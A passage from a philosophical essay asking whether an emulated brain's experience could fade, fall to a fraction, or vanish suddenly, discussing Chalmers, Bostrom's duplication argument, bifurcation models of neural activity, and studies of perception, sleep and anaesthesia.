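Still, many people think the visual system contributes to visual experience rather than just carrying signals. For them the partial brain is a serious problem. Chalmers set aside patients who deny their blindness, on the grounds that their ability to form beliefs is damaged. In Mallah's case that ability could be intact but receiving misleading signals. So anyone who argues that Mira's experience is unchanged because her faculties work should add the condition that the signals her judgements rely on come from their usual sources.

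An ordinary degradation series is much less likely to fool her. When the brightness cells misfire, they pass their errors on to the rest of her brain, and she does worse at sorting cards. To hide the loss, a region would have to lose internal detail while its outgoing signals stayed almost perfect. Random damage rarely does that, but engineers might do it by accident if they adjust the network after every step until its output looks right again. Those adjustments would provide a rough version of Mallah's boundary conditions. The shrunken model of the visual cortex was adjusted in this way, and it still favoured the correct angles after losing most of its internal interaction.

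People can also fail to notice a gradual change in their experience, which is more ordinary and doesn't threaten Chalmers's premise. People whose cataracts slowly yellow and dull their sight often realize how much has changed only after surgery. Mira with 16 greys might likewise insist that photographs look the way they always did. She would be wrong about the change, but she can still be right about how the photographs look to her now, which is all the premise concerns.

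### Does consciousness itself have degrees?

Some of the disagreement about whether consciousness comes in degrees is verbal. According to Conscious Entities' *Degrees of consciousness* (2019), the philosopher William Lycan thinks the answer depends on whether one means basic perceptual consciousness, awareness of one's own mental states, or phenomenal consciousness. IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?* says that perception "certainly admits degrees", and in this sense Mira is less conscious of her surroundings with 4 greys than she was with 64. It is harder to say whether phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be her, also comes in degrees.

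Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in a 2016 article that waking, drowsiness, anaesthesia and coma can't be placed on a single scale of levels of consciousness, as doctors and neuroscientists often do. People in these states differ in several respects, including what they can be conscious of and what they can do with that awareness, and these differences don't put the states in a single order. A sighted person is conscious of more things than a blind person, but on their view that doesn't make her more conscious. In *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard* (2016), they replied to two critics who wanted to keep the idea that consciousness comes in degrees.

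The critics, Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard, agree that several factors matter. In *Multiple Factors and Multiple Mechanisms Determine the Quality of Conscious Experiences* (2018), they restate their view that experiences come in degrees and that these factors determine the degree. Attention influences the quality of an experience, and they allow that other mechanisms might too.

The two sides could agree about everything Mira does and still describe her noisy greys differently. Someone who thinks that the quality of an experience sets its degree can say that she experiences a blurred grey to a lower degree than a crisp one. The other side can say that she is fully conscious of a blurred grey, as Schwitzgebel would presumably say about the pink. The second description seems better for this example, because noise in the brightness cells gives no reason to think that anything has changed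 except how the greys look.

Consciousness may still come in degrees, even though lost detail is poor evidence for them. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues that the most prominent objections to degrees fail. He thinks that whether consciousness has degrees depends on which theory of it is true, and that most theories imply that it does. Integrated information theory is an obvious candidate, because Φ can be higher or lower. But Φ measures how a system's parts affect one another, so it would not necessarily fall along with the number of greys Mira can tell apart.

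Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that "conscious" sometimes works as a minimal-standard adjective, like "wet". They are replying to sceptics who say that asking whether experience could lose detail makes no sense, because "conscious" doesn't allow "more" or "slightly". A towel with any water in it counts as wet, and it can still get wetter. If "conscious" is like that, a badly degraded Mira could be less conscious than the reference emulation and still be conscious without qualification. How people use the word can't settle what happens in her emulated brain, but it does mean that a theory on which consciousness comes in degrees isn't nonsense.

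Evolution gives another reason to take degrees of consciousness seriously. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, points out that if experience originated gradually, it would have been only partly present in some creatures, which some philosophers say is impossible. The images that come to mind are waking from sleep, light dawning and colours emerging. But colours emerging is a change in the contents of experience, and it is easy to imagine because the person watching is already conscious. Chalmers's trilobites raise the same difficulty, because saying that experience "fades" along the chain could mean either that a trilobite's experience is poorer than ours or that a trilobite is less conscious than we are.

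### A poorer experience or a fraction of one?

If detail is all that Mira loses, she has one experience with less in it. Someone who sees only 4 shades of grey is having a whole experience, not three-tenths of one, just as a black-and-white film is a whole film. Fractional experience would mean having a smaller quantity of the same kind of experience, whereas losing detail changes what the experience is like.

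When Mira goes from 64 greys to 16, she keeps 25% of the greys, 67% of the bits and 6% of the pairs. The richness of her experience can be measured in many ways, and all three figures are correct, but nothing about her experience makes any one of them the amount that is left.

Mallah's partial brain makes a fractional amount of consciousness seem more natural, because he says the partial brain has less consciousness, and half of a brain may really be missing. But in his own example, the partial brain loses only the units and still has a complete thought about the tens.

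Degrees of consciousness wouldn't automatically give fractions either. A theory might imply only that Mira is less conscious than before, as one day can be colder than another, and not how many times less. Even if a theory assigned a number to her level of consciousness, we would need a further argument that a headache at half that level counts as half a headache.

Loss of detail also can't fully explain what happens to experience, because the series continues after the detail has gone. If every brightness cell is wrong half the time, Mira can't tell black from white. She might still experience one unvarying grey, which would be as complete an experience as any other, or she might have no visual experience at all. The difference between these two cases isn't a further loss of detail, because she has no distinctions left to lose.

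## Could there be less experience without any change in how it feels?

If ten people have the same headache, there is more pain than if one person has it, although it feels no different to any of them. Mira could have less experience in this sense without losing any shade of grey. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that the amount of an experience doesn't have to be a whole number. In his view, a computer with unreliable parts could produce 0.85 of an experience that feels exactly like a complete one. That would be fractional experience in the strict sense. His argument begins with two identical brains.

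### One pain or two?

Suppose two brains match atom for atom and both are in severe pain. Bostrom asks whether there are two pains or only one, which both brains produce. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. This is a separate question from how many people there are, since one person might conceivably have two indistinguishable experiences at once.

Bostrom's case for Duplication is partly ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world. Bostrom also finds it far-fetched that torturing someone would be less bad if the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere, as Unification implies. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as he thinks cosmological data suggest, because random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone did. Under Unification, every possible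 pain would already exist, so nobody could cause a new one. Duplication avoids this conclusion but leaves open what one more pain adds to an infinite total.

Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary scientific evidence. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 K. In a big enough universe, a few unlucky observers will get a reading of 3.1 K. A reading of 2.7 K is still good evidence, because if the temperature is 2.7 K, far more observers will see 2.7 than 3.1. But on Unification there is only one of each exact type of experience, however many brains have it. Seeing 3.1 would then be as common as seeing 2.7, so the reading would not be evidence of the true temperature.

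Unification also has the odd consequence that a person's brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a sequence of states that a brain in a distant galaxy had already gone through.

The only opponent of Duplication that Bostrom found in print was Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces until all the matter has changed places. If you start as one of these brains, you end up at the other end of the table, though you never moved. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this may be a puzzle about people, but at every moment there are still two lumps of brain matter, each with its own experience. His reply seems right, and the simple copying case makes Duplication plausible without assuming anything about the size of the universe.

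### Splitting a computer lengthways

Bostrom next assumes that a computer running a suitable program would have experience, which is also the assumption behind Mira's reference emulation. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a simulated mind and the virtual world around it, and then splits the computer in two. He slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through each wire, along a plane that no current crosses, then cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart. Two computers now run the program, so by Duplication there are two experiences.

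The second experience must have begun when the insulation went in, because picturing a plane through the wires changes nothing, and moving the halves apart only separates circuits that already worked independently. No current was crossing the plane, so the insulation only removed the possibility of current crossing it. Before, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the blockage through the lower half. Bostrom concludes that something like counterfactual dependence helps to determine how many minds there are.

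He gets the same result from an account of computation that he knew from a working paper and that Klein later published in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008). On this account, whether a system runs a program depends on the dispositions of its working parts, so a computation doesn't need idle extra machinery. The two halves of a wire have separate dispositions only when insulation separates them.

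Engineers could also insulate the computer one component at a time. Doubling a single logic gate and rejoining its outputs would not double any experience, because one gate's activity is far too simple to produce any. But if a large enough part of the circuit runs as two independent copies for long enough, Bostrom thinks part of the stream of experience exists twice. Both copies of that part are complete, so there might be two experiences of the crowd's roar and one of everything else.

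A leaky insulator is harder to describe. Suppose the sheet runs through the whole computer and, at every point, a random device lets a signal across with probability P, which ranges from 0 (perfect insulation) to 1 (no insulation). If P is high and the devices reset constantly, signals keep crossing and there is one computer. But every device might, by an extraordinary fluke, block its signal throughout a run. The two halves would then work separately, although nothing reliably kept them apart. Bostrom asks whether we should say that there are 1.78 experiences, or that it is indeterminate whether there are one or two. He points out that the same question arises for a single, unsplit computer with unreliable parts.

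### Three lucky runs

An AND gate should output 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom imagines a gate that follows this rule 95% of the time and otherwise picks its output at random. Since a random pick is right half the time, the gate gives the correct output 97.5% of the time. A complex program on a computer built from such gates would nearly always go wrong. But suppose Mira's program runs on such a computer for ten seconds and, by luck, every gate gives the correct output. Bostrom distinguishes three ways this could happen.

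| How the parts work | What happens during the run | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable core, which a chance device can disable | The device never disables a core | The program runs |
| A reliable core, which a chance device can disable | The device disables some cores, but their random outputs happen to be right | Chance only imitates the program |
| No reliable core, since the response itself is a matter of chance | Every part happens to respond correctly | The program runs to some degree |

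When no core fails, each part has the right disposition and exercises it. The chance devices are then like Shiller's bomb that never goes off. According to Bostrom's verdict, they do no more harm than the bomb does to the bystander, so Mira has one whole experience.

When some cores fail, their outputs don't depend on their inputs. The match with Mira's program is a coincidence, so Bostrom says the computer didn't run the program. That seems too strict if only one gate in billions failed for a millisecond. But he could treat such cases like the component-by-component insulation and describe them without fractions, by asking which stretches of circuit were still working properly and what experience they would produce on their own.

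Parts that are themselves probabilistic don't allow this. Bostrom's example is a gate that outputs 1 with probability 0.99 when both inputs are 1, and outputs 0 with probability 0.99 otherwise. It has no core that could be working or disabled. We can imagine a series of computers built from gates like this, ranging from perfectly reliable gates to gates whose outputs are pure chance, with the same lucky run happening on each. The computer with reliable gates produces Mira's experience, while the one with purely random gates isn't running her program at all.

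Bostrom thinks that at intermediate levels of reliability, either all the pieces of the experience are present or none are, because every part of the system is equally unreliable. He also finds it implausible that a full experience would vanish when the gates became very slightly less reliable than some exact figure. The only option he sees left is that the experience keeps its character while its amount falls smoothly from one to zero.

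"Intensity" would be a misleading name for this amount, because an intense pain feels different from a mild one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* raises the related question of whether pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness.

On Bostrom's account, the amount of experience depends on what is inside a gate, not only on how often it errs. Suppose a gate draws a random number u between 0 and 1. If u is below 0.01 it outputs 1, if u is 0.99 or more it outputs 0, and otherwise it follows the AND rule. This gate has the same output probabilities as Bostrom's 0.99 gate, so nobody could tell the two apart by testing their outputs, but it has a reliable core that works 98% of the time. In a lucky run where every u falls in the middle range, a system built from these gates would produce a whole experience on his account, while one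 built from gates without a core would produce only a fraction.

### Which fraction?

Bostrom offers 0.85 and 0.3 as examples of quantities of experience but gives no formula. His argument requires only that the quantity fall smoothly from one to zero as the parts become more random, and many formulas do that.

Take a component with two states and an error rate e. One measure is 1 − 2e, which is the share of the time that the input controls the output in the gate with a core. Another is channel capacity, the standard measure in information theory of how much a component's output can convey about its input. In bits per use, it is

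C = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

when both kinds of error are equally likely.

| Error rate | Channel capacity | 1 − 2e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At an error rate of 10%, Mira has about half an experience by one measure and four-fifths of one by the other. At 49%, the two measures give about 0.0003 and 0.02. Both meet every condition in Bostrom's argument, as would countless other measures.

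There is also no rule for combining the parts. We could average their figures or multiply them. Multiplying gives absurd results in a system as large as a brain. Take the earlier case of 100 billion neurons updating every millisecond, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of error. If each update contributes a factor of 1 − 2e, the product is 0.82 after one millisecond and about 10⁻⁸⁷ after one second. An almost perfect emulation would have practically no experience, and the longer the experience lasted, the less of it there would be. Averaging avoids this, but Bostrom's argument gives no reason to choose it.

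The size of one unit of experience is also unclear. Living neurons are noisy, so if perfectly reliable parts produce one unit, an ordinary person may have less than one. An emulation that behaved just like that person but ran on more reliable parts would then have more experience.

### Joe with less of the same red

Bostrom uses this idea against the fading argument. In Chalmers's story Joe's reds fade to pink, and in Searle's the patient goes blind, so the character of the experience changes in both. If only the quantity fell, Joe would still see bright red. He would be right to say so, and he would not be missing any change in how things looked.

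According to Bostrom, going from 1 unit of pain to 0.3 is a drop in the same sense as going from two people having a pain to one. This explanation relies on Duplication, because on Unification the second person added nothing. Bostrom says that unreliable computers would raise the problem of fractions even for someone who rejected Duplication, but that person would need another explanation of what there is less of.

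He claims only to have undermined one argument for organizational invariance, and allows that the principle may be plausible on other grounds. He also doesn't claim that infants, other animals or people falling asleep have fractional experience. In those cases the character of experience clearly changes, and it is hard to say whether its quantity changes too.

Joe's case also differs from that of the unreliable computer. The reason to think the computer has less experience is that it runs its program only to some degree. Joe's chips are perfectly reliable and his organization is intact, so someone who thinks his experience has shrunk needs another reason, such as the view that only neurons contribute to experience. But on that view, if the surgeons replaced his visual neurons first, we would expect him to lose his sight and keep his hearing, which would change how things seem to him. He would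 then be wrong when he talked about red uniforms, and Chalmers's objection would apply again. For the quantity of experience to fall evenly, whichever neurons remained would have to support the whole experience together, to a lesser degree.

### Is a lucky run a run of the program?

Many accounts of computation require a system to follow its program reliably, not by luck. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers Putnam's claim that a rock runs every program by requiring the links between a system's states to be "reliable or lawful". The system must move from each state to the right next state in "all (or perhaps most)" situations, not just happen to do so during a particular period, such as 12:00 to 12:07. Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, rejects parts of Chalmers's account but also requires a system to conform reliably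 to the program's instructions. On these views, a computer that reaches the right states by luck may not be running Mira's program at all, in which case there would be no experience, not even a fraction of one.

This is convincing for gates that are almost random, but much less so for gates that are right 99% of the time, because reliability comes in degrees and every physical computer has some chance of error. "Most" doesn't settle where to draw the line either. In a computer with 1,000 of Bostrom's 0.99 gates, each gate usually responds correctly, but all 1,000 almost never do so in the same tick. A defender of the requirement has to say whether it applies to each gate or to the whole computer, and how much unreliability is too much. An exact figure would bring back the sharp cut-off that Bostrom finds implausible.

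A better objection is that programs can be probabilistic too. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, says that simple changes would extend his account of implementation to such programs, and Rescorla says extending his own account to them is straightforward. On these extended accounts, a computer whose gates are right with probability 0.99 fully runs a program with instructions like "output 1 with probability 0.99". It does so on every run, whichever outputs the gates happen to give. Since living brains are noisy, some noisy programs presumably support a whole experience.

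Bostrom could reply that a program of pure coin flips supports no experience, so something must still happen to experience as the noise increases. That's true, but it changes the question to which programs support experience, and a computer can run each candidate program completely. He gets fractional amounts of experience only by treating the error-free program as the one that matters and asking how closely the noisy computer follows it.

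### Could the fraction be a way of speaking?

Bostrom also considers the view that, in the in-between cases, it is indeterminate whether the computer is running the program. He thinks our ordinary way of counting minds is too blunt to describe such cases, and that we could then replace it with a more precise one that allows fractions, much as we might replace "tall" with a height in centimetres.

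But centimetres work because there is already a definite height to measure. With Mira, we would have to choose between 0.53 and 0.80 without knowing what either figure measured. In defending Duplication, Bostrom says that whether copying a brain adds pain matters too much in practice for "an arbitrary verbal convention" to settle. The same should hold for whether a noisy computer contains half a pain or four-fifths of one. If it is indeterminate whether the computer runs the program, a formula can give us a consistent way of talking about it, but we can't use it to discover how much experience there is.

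### Mogensen's dilemma

Mogensen argues in a footnote that a difference in quantity isn't enough to answer the fading argument, because we also need to know what happens in the rest of the series. If every drop in quantity preserves the character of the experience, Robot, at the end of the series, still has the experience. If every drop but the last preserves it, a vivid experience disappears suddenly. Bostrom did not object to Chalmers's dismissal of sudden disappearance, so neither answer seems open to him.

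We can test this on a series of lucky runs in which noise rises continuously. Let the error rate e go from 0 to 0.5, and let the quantity of experience be 1 − 2e. For every e below 0.5 there is some experience, and its reds are as bright as they were without noise. At 0.5 there is none, so the series fits the second half of Mogensen's dilemma. But very little experience disappears at the end. A last step from 0.4999 to 0.5 would remove 0.0002 of an experience, and smaller steps would remove less. If we measured quantity by channel capacity instead, the same step would remove about 0.00000003.

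Chalmers's objections to sudden disappearance don't apply here. A tiny change in noise makes a tiny change in the quantity of experience, which fits Chalmers's claim, quoted by Mogensen, that one magnitude depends continuously on another in every known case. The end point isn't arbitrary either, because at an error rate of 0.5 the outputs no longer depend on the inputs. Similarly, a red candle stays just as red as it burns down until it is gone, and nobody thinks this involves a strange jump in nature.

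The dilemma therefore fails if the quantity approaches zero. It would succeed if the quantity levelled off at, say, 0.4 and then dropped, but Bostrom says that the degree of experience varies smoothly with the reliability of the parts. The same defence could work for the series from Chalmers to Robot. If each of 100 billion neurons contributed equally to the quantity, replacing the last one would remove a hundred-billionth of an experience. Mogensen is right that Bostrom owes an account of that series, but it is harder to explain why silicon would reduce the quantity, and do so evenly, than to explain how the quantity could reach zero smoothly.

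### Why a coarse emulation is different

Suppose engineers lengthen Mira's time steps, round her voltages and run the result on hardware that never makes an error. The simulated cell with 10 ms steps fires too often compared with the detailed program, but it does so every time. Because it follows its own program without error, any formula based on reliability gives it a quantity of 1.

According to Rescorla, a system implements a program only if the program describes it accurately. An idealized model may be useful, but the system doesn't literally run it. So coarse Mira fully runs a simpler program and doesn't run the detailed one even partially, although many of her states still change roughly as it requires.

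If the coarse-graining is exact, Mira was already running the simpler program before the engineers changed anything, because, as Chalmers points out, any system that runs a complex program also runs many simpler ones. This doesn't mean that detailed Mira had two experiences, since nothing separates the two programs the way insulation separates the halves of Bostrom's wires. Removing the unneeded detail leaves the simpler program running as completely as before.

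We could still score how closely coarse Mira matches the detailed program, and a coarser emulation might get 0.7. But that would be no reason to think it has 0.7 of an experience. Mira's sister has a whole experience of her own, even though her brain follows different rules from Mira's almost everywhere. The reference emulation also matches the original brain imperfectly, so it too would get a fraction if scored against that brain.

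The simpler program may support a different experience, perhaps one with fewer greys, and a simple enough program supports none. Bostrom accepts that some programs are too simple for experience, and gives a single logic gate as an example. But when he describes stretches of circuit growing from one gate to a whole computer, he says that fragments of a stream of experience appear, and he doesn't assign fractions to them. A coarse emulation's experience can change gradually by losing contents, so we don't need a falling quantity of experience to explain the change. We might still want one near the end of the series, where hardly any content is left to lose, but the reason would have to come from a theory about which programs support experience, not from the unreliability of the hardware.

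Adding noise doesn't automatically give a fractional quantity of experience either. Bostrom's argument covers runs in which nothing goes wrong, but a noisy brain emulation makes errors all the time. When Mira's brightness cells misfire, she confuses greys, which can change what her experience is like. Any drop in quantity would be in addition to this change, and would come from errors that her parts could have made but didn't.

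How the engineers produce the noise also matters. They would probably have the program draw a random number and give a wrong answer whenever the number fell below a threshold. The hardware would run this program reliably, including the random-number generator, and each simulated neuron would have a working core that the program sometimes bypassed. If the program happened to bypass none of the cores during a run, then by Bostrom's reasoning Mira would have one whole experience. To give her a fraction of an experience, the engineers would have to build her from parts whose own responses were random.

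## Could experience vanish at a single step?

Experience might stay whole for hundreds of steps and then vanish at the next. Mira would see the whole basketball game at step 412 and have no experience at all at step 413. Chalmers dismisses sudden disappearance for the replacement series. His reasons are weaker for an emulation whose workings change, because weakening a network only slightly can make its activity collapse.

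### Why Chalmers rules it out

Chalmers objects that a sudden loss of experience would need a brute discontinuity in nature. He also asks where the loss would occur. Experience might vanish when half the neurons are left, or a quarter, but nothing about either fraction explains why it should matter. If replacing one neuron ended experience, surgeons could replace that neuron's parts gradually instead, and exchanging a few molecules would then abolish experience.

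In a footnote he considers the reply that small causes often have large effects in nonlinear systems. He answers that the dependence in those systems is steep but still continuous, because it comes from many gradual dependencies acting together, and "there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity". If a small change in one quantity takes another from 100 to 0, an even smaller change takes it to 50. Applied to experience, this means that some system in the series has half-faded experience, so the reply becomes the fading hypothesis, which he thinks Joe's case refutes.

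He is right about the value of a quantity at a fixed moment. But the state a system eventually settles into can jump, even if every law governing the system is smooth.

### A network that switches itself off

A bifurcation is a sudden change in how a system can behave in the long run, caused by a smooth change in one of its parameters. Take a group of neurons that excite one another. Let a be their average activity and w the strength of their connections, or coupling. A simple equation for the group is

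τ da/dt = −a + w a²/(1 + a²)

The term −a makes the activity decay if nothing sustains it, at a rate set by the time constant τ. The other term is the excitation the group feeds back to itself. It is very small when activity is low, because weak inputs rarely push a neuron to its threshold. It levels off when activity is high, because neurons have a maximum firing rate.

The activity stays constant where the two terms balance. They balance at a = 0, when the group is silent, and also wherever a² − wa + 1 = 0, which gives

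a = (w ± √(w² − 4)) / 2

The larger value is a level of activity that the group can sustain by itself, and the smaller one is a threshold. Activity that starts above the threshold moves to the sustained level, and activity that starts below it dies out. If w is less than 2, the square root is not a real number, so the group can't sustain any activity. The table uses a time constant of 20 ms.

| Coupling | Sustained activity | Threshold | Time to recover from a small disturbance |
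|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.62 | 0.38 | 27 ms |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 33 ms |
| 2.1 | 1.37 | 0.73 | 66 ms |
| 2.01 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 201 ms |
| Below 2 | None | None | None |

As the coupling falls from 3 to 2, the sustained activity falls from 2.62 to 1. Any further reduction takes it to 0. The group cannot sustain an activity of 0.5 at any coupling. The drop occurs at a fold bifurcation, where the sustained level and the threshold meet and both disappear.

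Chalmers's footnote still holds at any given moment, because the activity at that moment depends continuously on the coupling. If the coupling drops to 1.99, the activity stays near 1 for a little over a second before it collapses. At 1.9999 it stays there for more than twelve seconds. So ten seconds after the drop, some coupling very close to 1.9998 leaves the activity at 0.5. But all these in-between networks are already falling silent, and they exist only within a tiny range of couplings. Engineers who lowered the coupling by 0.01 at each step would almost certainly skip them.

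Suppose Mira's experience depends on self-sustaining activity of this kind. Then it could disappear without a strange law of nature, since the law linking activity to experience could be smooth. The point at which it disappears would not be arbitrary either, because the critical value of 2 follows from the equation. This does not support the claim that experience vanishes in Chalmers's own series, where every chip does exactly what its neuron did and the coupling never falls.

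The equation also shows that the group loses more than half of its activity before it collapses, so Mira's experience might fade for a long time and then suddenly stop.

Whether a detailed emulation would fail like this is an empirical question. The shrunken visual cortex lost its ability to tell angles apart somewhere between two consecutive tested sizes, so the loss may have been steep rather than sudden.

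### What noise does to the edge

Real groups of neurons are finite and noisy, so their average activity fluctuates. If each neuron's activity varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 neurons has a standard deviation of 0.1. At a coupling of 2.01, the gap between the sustained level and the threshold is 0.2, or two standard deviations, and random fluctuations will soon push the activity below the threshold. With 10,000 neurons the gap is twenty standard deviations, and the activity could last almost indefinitely. The real margin is somewhat smaller, because near the edge the group recovers slowly from disturbances, so they build up.

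A small noisy group therefore has no exact coupling strength at which its activity ends. Instead, the activity lasts for shorter periods as the coupling weakens. The average over many runs would decline smoothly, although in nearly every run the activity would be either up or gone.

If Mira's experience followed the activity, it would come and go, as it does for someone who keeps nodding off. She might be conscious for 18 seconds in every minute, which would give her 0.3 of a minute's experience without anything in her being three-tenths conscious. This fraction measures only how long her experience lasts, whereas Bostrom's fractions measure how much experience there is while it lasts.

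The network also shows hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on its past. Once the activity has died, raising the coupling back to 2.1 doesn't revive it, because something has to push the activity above 0.73 first. The step at which Mira's experience disappears could therefore depend on how the engineers start each emulation. The activity may survive for several more steps if they copy the running state across from the previous emulation than if they start each one from silence.

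### Ignition

Global workspace theory says that a person becomes conscious of something when information about it spreads across the brain and becomes available to memory, speech, planning and other systems. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues have developed the theory through computer models and many imaging studies (Windey and Cleeremans 2015, *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*). In their version, a strong enough signal causes ignition, in which distant regions excite one another and sustain the activity. A weaker signal dies out without spreading.

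The group of neurons above can serve as a crude model of ignition. Suppose the things Mira looks at push the group's activity to levels spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each one ignites only if that level passes the threshold. At a coupling of 3, 81% of them ignite, compared with 64% at 2.1 and 55% at 2.01. Just below 2, none ignite, however strong the stimulus.

Mira would therefore lose faint things first, such as a murmur at the back of the crowd, and then everything else at once. Both losses would show in her behaviour, because on this theory ignition makes information available for report, so she would stop mentioning the uniforms when she stopped seeing them.

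Under this theory, the engineers could also measure whether the long-distance loops still sustain activity. Rounding synapse strengths would matter little as long as they did, and the simulations with 4-bit weights make it plausible that they would in small networks. Cutting long-distance connections could matter a great deal, even if every region still worked well by itself.

### Do people see things all at once?

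If ignition is all-or-none, people should rarely partly see something. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, tested this with the attentional blink, in which people who spot one target in a rapid stream of images often miss another that follows soon after. Participants rated how visible the target words were on a continuous scale, but they used it in an all-or-none way. They either identified a word shown during the blink just as accurately as one shown outside it, or didn't detect it at all. A computer model of the workspace had predicted this pattern.

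Other experiments have found that people often partly see a stimulus. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists studies in which participants gave intermediate visibility ratings to shapes, moving dots and faint stripes. Sergent and Dehaene themselves found intermediate ratings for masked words, which are hard to see because another image follows them so quickly. A later study found intermediate ratings even for words shown during the attentional blink.

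Whether awareness appears gradual or all-or-none may depend partly on the rating scale. In *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, Overgaard (2006) answered Sergent and Dehaene with an experiment that compared ways of reporting. He and Thomas Ramsøy had already developed the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four points labelled "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear experience" and "clear experience". People do use the middle points. But *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* objects that someone who picks "brief glimpse" might have a dim awareness of the picture or be fully aware of a dim picture. According to the same paper, current methods can't distinguish graded awareness from all-or-none awareness of graded contents.

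Researchers have tried to avoid relying on ratings by asking people to reproduce what they saw. A participant might pick a square's colour on a wheel, and the size of her error shows how well she saw it. An analysis called mixture modelling treats some answers as noisy versions of the right colour and the rest as guesses. *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception* reports that changing the delay between two targets changed how often people saw the second one, but not how precisely they saw it. This suggests that a target either reached consciousness or didn't.

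That conclusion depends on the statistical model. If a signal gets weaker, a participant's errors should spread out, and the analysis should show lower precision. *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates of Memory Variability* notes that the measure of imprecision has a ceiling, and that participants were already close to it even when the first target should hardly have interfered. A weaker signal could then show up only as extra guesses. *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* reports data from 112 adults in the attentional blink and three other tasks. A model with a single continuum of signal strength, and no separate category of complete failures, easily accounted for the results of all four. The evidence from reproduction tasks therefore now seems to favor graded perception, though a continuous signal could still feed a mechanism that switches on once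 the signal reaches some level.

Recordings of brain activity give more support to the idea of a switch. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report* (2021) describes an experiment with sounds near the threshold of hearing. Between about a quarter and two-thirds of a second after it began, the same sound produced strong activity on some trials and weak activity on others. Participants tended to report hearing the sound when the activity was strong. The split also appeared when they listened without reporting anything, so answering can't have caused it.

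An earlier stage of processing seems to be graded. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures that influence perception of actual lines* cites recordings in which the best predictor of how clearly a person saw something was a graded brain response that comes before the all-or-none one. Someone who agrees with Lamme that visual experience occurs in loops at the back of the brain can say that experience tracks the graded activity, and that the later switch determines only what the person can report. A defender of the workspace will say that experience begins with the switch. The recordings fit both accounts, so they can't settle which kind of loss Mira would suffer until we decide which brain response goes with experience.

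These experiments also concern particular words, colours and sounds. Their participants were awake throughout and still had plenty of other experience when they failed to see a word. *Do we need a theory-based assessment of consciousness in the field of disorders of consciousness?* argues that the amount of content varies gradually, but that a person is either conscious or not. The closest everyday parallel to Mira losing all experience is falling asleep.

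### Falling asleep and going under

*Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* (Li, Ilina and colleagues, 2025) analysed the brain waves of 1,011 people (average age 69) as they fell asleep. The researchers computed 47 features of the signal every few seconds and measured how far the whole set was from its values at sleep onset, defined as the start of the first continuous minute of stage N2 sleep. This distance stayed fairly stable until about ten minutes before sleep onset, then dropped abruptly in the last few minutes.

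The equation for a fold bifurcation fitted the group's average curve closely (R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit) and put the tipping point 4.5 minutes before sleep onset. It fitted individual curves less closely, with an average R² of 0.69 among the 603 people whose curves the researchers could fit and who then slept steadily. Successive readings also became more alike before the tipping point, as expected if the brain was recovering more slowly from small disturbances. The recovery times in the table lengthen near the edge for the same reason.

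This is good evidence that the brain doesn't wind down at a steady rate as it falls asleep, but it is weaker evidence about experience. At the group's tipping point, standard scoring still classed 94% of the participants as awake, so few of them can have lost consciousness then. The front and back of the brain also tipped at slightly different times, 3.30 and 3.75 minutes before sleep onset. The drop took minutes, long enough for thoughts to loosen and awareness of the surroundings to fade gradually. Chalmers's description of falling asleep as an everyday case of fading can therefore be right even if the brain passes a tipping point.

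Anaesthesia appears to show hysteresis. In experiments, mice and fruit flies stopped responding at one concentration of an anaesthetic and started again only at a lower one. Researchers call this resistance to changing state "neural inertia". A fold could produce it, since a network that has fallen silent needs stronger coupling to restart than it needed to stay active. But the same gap would appear if the drug left the brain more slowly than it left the blood. An unresponsive animal may also still be having experiences, as some anaesthetized people do when they dream.

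Bostrom's caution about fractional experience also applies here, because any change in the quantity of experience comes with a change in its character. As a person drifts into dreamless sleep or anaesthesia, her awareness could break into fragments that become briefer, rarer and more diffuse until none are left. A sharp tipping point in brain waves could mark either the end of one rich experience or the end of a long series of thinner ones.

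### When the hardware is what counts

Global workspace theory is about what a system does with information, whereas integrated information theory, founded by Giulio Tononi, is about the physical causes and effects among the system's parts. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) explains what this means for brain emulation. Brains have a high Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, because their neurons form dense feedback loops. In a digital computer, each transistor depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine, so Tononi and Christof Koch expect the computer to break up into many small systems, each with a low Φ, whatever program it runs. They conclude that even a perfect simulation of a brain, synapse by synapse, would experience nothing.

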